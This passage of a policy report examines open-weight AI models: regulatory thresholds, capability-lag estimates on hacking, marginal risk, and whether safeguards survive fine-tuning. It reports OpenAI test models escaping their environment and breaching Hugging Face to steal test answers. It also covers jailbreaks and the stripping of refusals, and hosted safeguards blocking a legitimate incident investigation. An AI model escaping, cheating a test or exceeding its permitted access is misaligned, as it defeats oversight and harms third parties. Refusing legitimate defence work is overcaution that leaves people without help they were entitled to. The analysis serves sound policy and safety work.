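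By the estimates above, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 all fall below California's compute threshold. Later training can push a model over it, because SB 53 counts the compute used for retraining toward the total, as Huxiu points out.

Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford safety staff and outside tests, but it's a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model and still have less than $500 million in revenue. Open-weight developers are especially likely to be in this position because they give their models away. The threshold therefore exempts them from the framework, even though safety work before release matters most for their models.

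Computation thresholds miss models that reach high capability with little computation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025), published soon after DeepSeek's rise, identified three causes: more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation saves computation because the stronger model's developer has already done most of the computationally intensive work. Magic's training run, which used less than a fifth of the computation set by the European threshold, is a recent example of efficiency. A fixed threshold also continues to cover old models, such as Llama 3.1, long after others have overtaken them.

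The figures also come from the developers. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. If a model's weights are open, anyone can rerun the tests to check the results, but the weights don't reveal how much computation went into training.

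The European rules are also harder to apply to models that a company has not released. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this may exclude the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face during testing. The gap is probably narrower than that, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training and developers must give notice before release. It is unclear whether the rules cover a model that a company intends to keep for its own use.

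The Commission's power to designate models could fill several of these gaps, since it does not depend on any single numerical threshold. But someone must first notice that a model below the threshold is dangerous, and the evidence may emerge only once people use it. For an open-weight model, designation at that point could only bind the developer's later conduct.

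## How far open-weight models trail, and whether safeguards last

A developer matters to a safety agreement if its models will soon be able to do what the agreement is meant to prevent. If OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to a dangerous hacking capability and another company publishes weights with the same capability five months later, defenders get five months to prepare. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. The safeguards that developers train into open-weight models add little protection, because other people can remove most of them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has lasted much better, but the good results come mainly from biology.

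### The lag in hacking

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published its first estimate of this lag, four to seven months, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

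AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites, with five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the eight hardest usually require at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

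AISI then used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was released. So the upper figure of seven months applies to GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind.

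AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-protected company. However, AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

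The July study could not show whether open-weight developers would keep pace with the newest closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with Anthropic's, which had been released in June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same.

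Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which partly makes up for the lag. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Some attacks also don't need the best model. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

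### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index of general capability. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

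The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests open-weight models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro much further behind than Epoch's average would suggest. CAISI (2026) later judged that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index restricted to hacking for the next version, GLM-5.3.

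| Source | Date | Models and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
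| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4 to 5 months |

Much of the variation in how far open-weight models trail comes from the tasks tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on a general index when Moonshot published its weights, but more than four months behind on AISI's cyber ranges. Results also vary between hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws in software, but trailed both on a test of developing attacks that exploit such flaws.

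The estimated lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results from nine public and eight private tests. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. If so, estimates based mainly on public tests understate the lag.

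The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score on the general index on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out. An estimate made on release day will therefore be shorter than an average over several months, like Epoch's.

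Estimates of how far open-weight models trail can shift by months depending on the statistical rule for deciding when one has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so Epoch's rule may treat the two as level. A stricter rule would require a higher score, and it raises Epoch's estimate of the average lag from four months to six.

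All these estimates leave out models that closed developers keep private. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, and laboratories may have had private models at a given level of capability well before selling one. Open-weight models therefore probably trail the large laboratories' internal models by longer than the published figures.

Private tests of hacking are the best guide for an agreement about hacking, and they suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months. The leading open-weight developers have changed places quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in hacking in July, a month after GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.3 led Epoch's hacking index in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. A forum that included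 only Z.ai or only Moonshot would have left out the developer of the leading open-weight model for part of that period. Neither company's lead over other open-weight developers is secure enough to justify a permanent membership list based on it.

### Marginal risk

A short lag can be an argument for or against releasing weights. It means that dangerous capabilities spread quickly, but it may also mean that one more release changes little. Marginal risk, which Meta's framework relies on, is the difference between two risks:

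marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Nobody can observe both of these, since a developer either releases a model or doesn't. Researchers instead run the same dangerous-capability tests on the new model and on existing ones, and sometimes add uplift studies. The difference in scores is only a rough measure of what the new model adds, because a higher score may be little help to an attacker who lacks a laboratory or a target.

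Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a fuller method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a threat, establishes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and looks for evidence that open models make it worse. They also consider how easily people could defend against the added danger, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse left out some of these steps. Tse and colleagues reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

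The result depends heavily on which alternatives the assessor includes. A closed model with the same capability is a fair comparison only if an attacker could get it to help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards in place. If that is right, GLM-5.3 gave attackers something they could not easily get from Claude, even though Claude had reached the same level earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison needs some caution, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

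Developers who compare each new model only with the latest release can miss a growing danger. Suppose each of five new models lets another 2% of would-be attackers complete a dangerous task. Each model looks acceptable next to its predecessor, but together the five let another 10% of would-be attackers succeed. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. A developer could do this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024.

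A full assessment of the risks would also account for the benefits to defenders, who can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and use it to find flaws in their own software. These benefits are hard to measure in the same units as the risks, and companies and campaigners often disagree about release because they weigh the two differently.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous it could become if skilled attackers modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training versions of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and hacking. An ordinary safety test would have measured how often the released model refused such tasks, but refusals matter much less once attackers can alter the model.

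For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web as it worked. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, and with existing open-weight models.

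The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 in both areas, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reported that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the altered gpt-oss without any special training. This makes it more convincing that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, since someone could presumably have strengthened the existing model too.

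The study's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 concerns absolute danger, and it relies on OpenAI's own definition of "High" and its own judgement that o3 fell short. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models addresses marginal risk, and the result would have been different if DeepSeek or Alibaba had released weaker models that year. OpenAI had an interest in both results because it wanted to release gpt-oss, but for the study it tried much harder to make the model dangerous than developers usually do.

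The results are weak evidence about newer models. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3, while Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. A developer of a model like Kimi could copy OpenAI's method but could not rely on OpenAI's conclusion. Attackers may also find better training methods or tools after a release, so even a thorough test only estimates the worst case.

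### Which safeguards survive modification

After a model's main training, most developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. According to Tse and colleagues, even a small amount of fine-tuning can undo the refusal training.

CAISI's assessment found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks and AI agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But CAISI also noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so results from a chatbot can be misleading.

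Researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, a technique known as unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that a little further training has brought it back even with the best methods. Other researchers have tried to build in refusals that would take nearly as much effort to remove as training a new model. These tamper-resistant methods remain promising but unreliable. Some looked stronger in early tests than they were, because the testers tried too narrow a range of modifications.

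The most encouraging evidence comes from controlling what a model learns in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used another model to judge many of them in context. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

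The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They withstood attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much training. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal because the attacker has to find good material and pay for the training, rather than uncover knowledge already in the model.

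Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, which is a serious limit now that many models can search the web. The researchers also measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether someone could build a weapon with the model's help. The model they tested had 6.9 billion weights, which is small for a modern model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

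Results elsewhere have been mixed. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well against narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxic language.

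Filtering may be least useful for hacking, where the lag is best documented. Knowledge that helps an attacker break into a program also helps a programmer repair it, so filtering out that knowledge could make the model worse at writing secure software. Even in biology, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents. A developer may accept that loss in a field its customers rarely use, but most of the leading open-weight developers compete on programming.

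Newer research may offer a way around this trade-off. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model during training, which the developer can then leave out when it publishes the weights. A company could reserve a model with strong hacking skills for vetted defenders and release a version without those skills. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only in small models.

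Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so a small developer of small models can worry less about tampering than Moonshot or Meta. If a forum wants a developer to filter its training data, it would need to involve the developer before the main training is finished, because filtering after that means starting again.

### What developers should do before release

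Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. Most are for researchers to solve, but they also show what developers cannot yet promise. For example, nobody can reliably predict which capabilities a model will acquire from a given set of training data. Even if a filter removes every document about a dangerous subject, the model may still be able to work out some of the missing information from related material.

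The framework by Tse and colleagues is more practical. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier, from planning to release and afterwards.

| Stage | Unsolved problem in Casper and colleagues | What Tse and colleagues ask of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deciding what to remove, at scale and across languages | Filter hazardous material, and estimate in advance how dangerous the model would be without safeguards |
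| Training | Building safeguards that withstand later changes | Combine several safeguards and do not rely on any one |
| Testing | Measuring what attackers could do with an altered model | Test the worst plausible versions, give auditors full access, and compare the model with existing ones |
| Release | Learning from limited access before publishing weights | Choose full, restricted or staged release, or postpone it |
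| After release | Tracing copies and how people use them | Prepare documentation and identifying marks in advance, and work with hosting platforms |

Tse and colleagues tell developers to test against the most skilled likely attacker, not the average user, because a professional team can alter a model and publish the result for people with little skill to download. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests if it changes the training, adds tools, or decides to publish the weights of a model it had offered only as a service.

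Developers then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone alters the model for harmful purposes, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer limits or delays access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new assessment. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others respond.

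The boundaries between zones depend on judgement. Developers have to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an altered version could do, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues deliberately set no separate threshold for any of these. That flexibility is sensible when the evidence is so uncertain, but it also means two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

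The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds it would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below it would get a simpler evaluation. This saves smaller developers a lot of work. But if the frontier jumps, as it did in hacking in spring 2026, a model can fall well behind and still be more dangerous than last year's leaders. The separate danger thresholds should catch such a model, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that it had crossed one.

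Z.ai had already tried staged release with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security companies test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but Anthropic's tests suggest the safeguards were still weak, so the staged release delayed misuse more than it prevented it. No known safeguard against misuse for hacking lasts well once the weights are public, so delaying that misuse may be the most an open-weight developer can do without withholding the model.

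Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model only if it has credible evidence that it can deal with the risks. Tse and colleagues would allow more releases, because they weigh the added danger against the benefits and against what is already available. The two approaches would probably lead to the same decision about a small research model, but they could lead to different decisions about the next version of Kimi or GLM. Its developers might show that it adds little to existing dangers, but they could hardly show that its safeguards will last.

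## The dispute over open release

In July 2026 a powerful Chinese model led American officials to discuss restricting open-weight models from China. More than 200 companies, including OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, signed a letter opposing limits on open weights. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. Both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about how much testing developers should do before release.

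### The events of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July as a paid service and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred K3 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that such early results might exaggerate how reliably the model does real work. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the two American models overall.

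David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, used Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation. He warned that approving models before release was "how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Two days later he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

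Other officials had wanted to act against Chinese models for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described plans from 2025 to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence. Another plan would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

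On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction foreign models found to be "stealing from our great companies", Quartz (2026) reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He claimed the company had switched between several access methods to avoid detection, but he did not explain how the government knew (CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said, also without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

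Even if Kratsios was right, distillation is a separate issue from openness. Moonshot could have copied Fable and kept K3 closed.

On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

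OpenAI's signature was a surprise because it had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, as had Anthropic (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). But OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter did not commit any company to publish a model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI may also have worried about the government deciding which models it could offer.

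On 27 July Moonshot released the weights of K3, the largest open-weight model so far, according to Feng (2026) in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Nvidia launched its security alliance the same day. That night Anthropic published Amodei's explanation of its position. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

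Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thought open weights might carry a higher risk of both. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with what the letter said about access, competition and customer control, but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

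The administration dropped the idea of restrictions for now and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarised New York Times reporting.

### Arguments for open release

Supporters of open release expect outside scrutiny to make models safer. Researchers who have the weights can look for weaknesses and build safeguards without asking the developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warned that restrictions would hide these models from American evaluators while everyone else could still use them.

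The July signatories cited open-source software as a precedent, but the comparison is imperfect. A programmer who reads source code can often see a fault and send a correction, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Finding a fault also doesn't repair the copies people already have. The weak safeguards on today's open-weight models are a reason to doubt that scrutiny leads to lasting repairs often enough.

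The letter's argument about defence is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt themselves. This is persuasive for software, where a company can use a model to find a flaw and repair it before anyone exploits it. Amodei's best counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is a factual question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer in both fields. The letter's general claim therefore goes further than its evidence, which comes from cybersecurity.

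Open weights also increase competition, because any company with enough servers can host the model. Rival hosts push the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Moonshot needed other hosts, since demand for K3 exceeded its own computing capacity within days and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of them out of business, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. They had an interest in saying so, but cheap models do matter more to a start-up than to Google.

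Amodei replied in August that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing. K3 supports his point, since its weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can run. Open release shifts some power from model developers to cloud and chip companies, several of which signed the letter. Economists could measure the effect on prices, but how much extra danger is worth accepting for cheaper models is a question of values.

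The letter presented open weights as a source of American independence, but the clearest example concerns other countries. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to block every customer to be sure of complying, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). The British government later began to assess the effects of losing access to American models. A British bank running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access throughout the shutdown.

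Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, however, and their developers have to follow Beijing's laws and content rules. A foreign government that adopted these models could end up depending on Beijing instead of Washington. China could not switch off copies already downloaded, but it could stop the next version from being released. Which dependence is worse is largely a political judgement. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for the United States to develop more open models of its own, which would give other countries a wider choice.

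The June order also illustrates the danger of a single point of failure, because one decision took two leading models away from everyone. Open weights protect against that kind of interruption, but not against a fault that many copies share. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported that developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. If Qwen had a hidden weakness, many of these models might have it too, and Alibaba could not repair them. This part of the dispute is factual, because engineers could test how often derived models inherit such weaknesses.

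### Arguments against open release

Opponents of open release argue first that it cannot be reversed, which the July signatories conceded in their letter. The signatories' best answer is that one more release may add little risk. That answer works well for a developer catching up with existing open-weight models, but not for the first developer to publish a given dangerous capability. With K3, Moonshot was closer than most developers to being the first.

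The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but open weights can't be recalled, so the harm may be demonstrated too late. People who accept the same estimate of the danger can still disagree about whether to require proof of harm or proof of safety, because some think publishing should be free by default and others worry more about an irreversible mistake. More testing can narrow that disagreement but cannot remove it.

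Another objection to open release is that users can remove the safeguards. The best reply is that developers might keep dangerous capabilities out of the published version. Amodei himself mentioned promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts. If such methods work in large models, the objection will weaken.

Opponents also argue that open weights give attackers a capable model that nobody monitors. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Anthropic's position, considered the concern about cyberattacks credible but doubted that restrictions would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. A state intelligence service can train a model, steal one or hire people who can carry out attacks without one. Withholding weights would mainly hinder less skilled criminals, and how much harm that would prevent is an empirical question.

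Banning American companies from using a published model is a poor way to keep it from attackers. A criminal abroad could still download K3. Restrictions would have to affect what Moonshot does before it publishes, and American regulators have no direct control over that.

### The Hugging Face breach

Both sides cited the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data processing. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and used them to move through several of the company's internal systems.

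Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion that its automated monitoring had detected. Investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading closed models, which turned out to be Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

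Hugging Face did not yet know who the attacker was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

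The breach is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence in an emergency. Using an open model also let the investigators keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems, a benefit that a closed service cannot easily match. A ban on hosting Chinese models might have deprived them of that model.

Hugging Face's experience is much weaker evidence that defenders need every powerful model to be open. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams more freedom with its models. If Hugging Face had had this access before the attack, closed models might have done the same analysis. Hugging Face recommended having a capable model ready to run locally before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

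Sacks drew the broader lesson that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By that reasoning, the least careful developer of a capable model would set the standard for everyone else. The argument has some force when the task is analysing an attack that has already happened, but it would be reckless to apply it to helping make a pathogen.

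The attacker did not use an open-weight model, so the breach doesn't show whether such models are safer or more dangerous in an attacker's hands. It does weaken the assumption that a closed developer always knows what its models are doing. Forlini, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, days after the attack had ended. But OpenAI could then deactivate and encrypt the prototype, which Moonshot could not do with K3 now.

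Rules about release would not have prevented the incident either, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. A forum that discussed only whether to publish weights would miss the danger from models that developers don't intend to release.

### The charge of regulatory capture

When Sacks refers to regulatory capture, he means that a company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can meet and its competitors cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain if open-weight models become harder to release. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had suggested banning open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

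This does not necessarily contradict Amodei's denial. The anonymous source did not identify the laboratories, and Anthropic openly supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would both hold back Chinese rivals without banning open weights. Amodei also argued publicly against the ban on business use, which he admitted would have protected companies like his from competition, and this counts against the crudest version of the charge.

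In August Amodei gave a fuller reply, which Kahn (2026) covered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models.

This is a good answer for a developer like Ai2, which would have little to do under most such rules. It is less convincing for a small company with a very capable model. A revenue threshold might exempt Moonshot, but the compulsory tests Amodei proposed in July would not, because they depend on capability. Even unregulated start-ups that build products on open-weight models could lose out if developers stopped publishing the models.

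The same test would affect open and closed models differently. Suppose Claude and Kimi have equal hacking skills. Anthropic could add filters to its service and argue that Claude was safe to sell, while Moonshot would have to show that Kimi was safe without filters. This difference is justified if the tests measure a real danger, even though Anthropic benefits from it, but a threshold set too low becomes a barrier to competition.

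Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. Kahn accepted this but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model that losing even one competitor would matter.

Anthropic has supported rules that would be costly for it too. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. This suggests Anthropic wants more than a convenient label of approval, though a rich company may accept a cost that hurts its rivals more.

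Commercial interest also explains much of the support for the July letter. For example, Replit, which signed the letter and builds on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure on prices. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" in the New York Times. A testing body with independent funding and published methods would do more to answer the charge of self-interest than either side's account of its own motives.

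### Positions between a ban and unrestricted release

One compromise is to release a model in stages after testing it, as Z.ai chose to do voluntarily with GLM-5.3. Under Amodei's compulsory tests, a developer might have to stop the release. Delay is useful in cybersecurity, where a few weeks may be enough to fix important flaws. It would be much less useful in biology if, as Amodei expects, defences take years to prepare, and the test result would then matter far more than the length of the delay.

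In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed giving the leading laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation. In return, any laboratory that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers choose Qwen or DeepSeek partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

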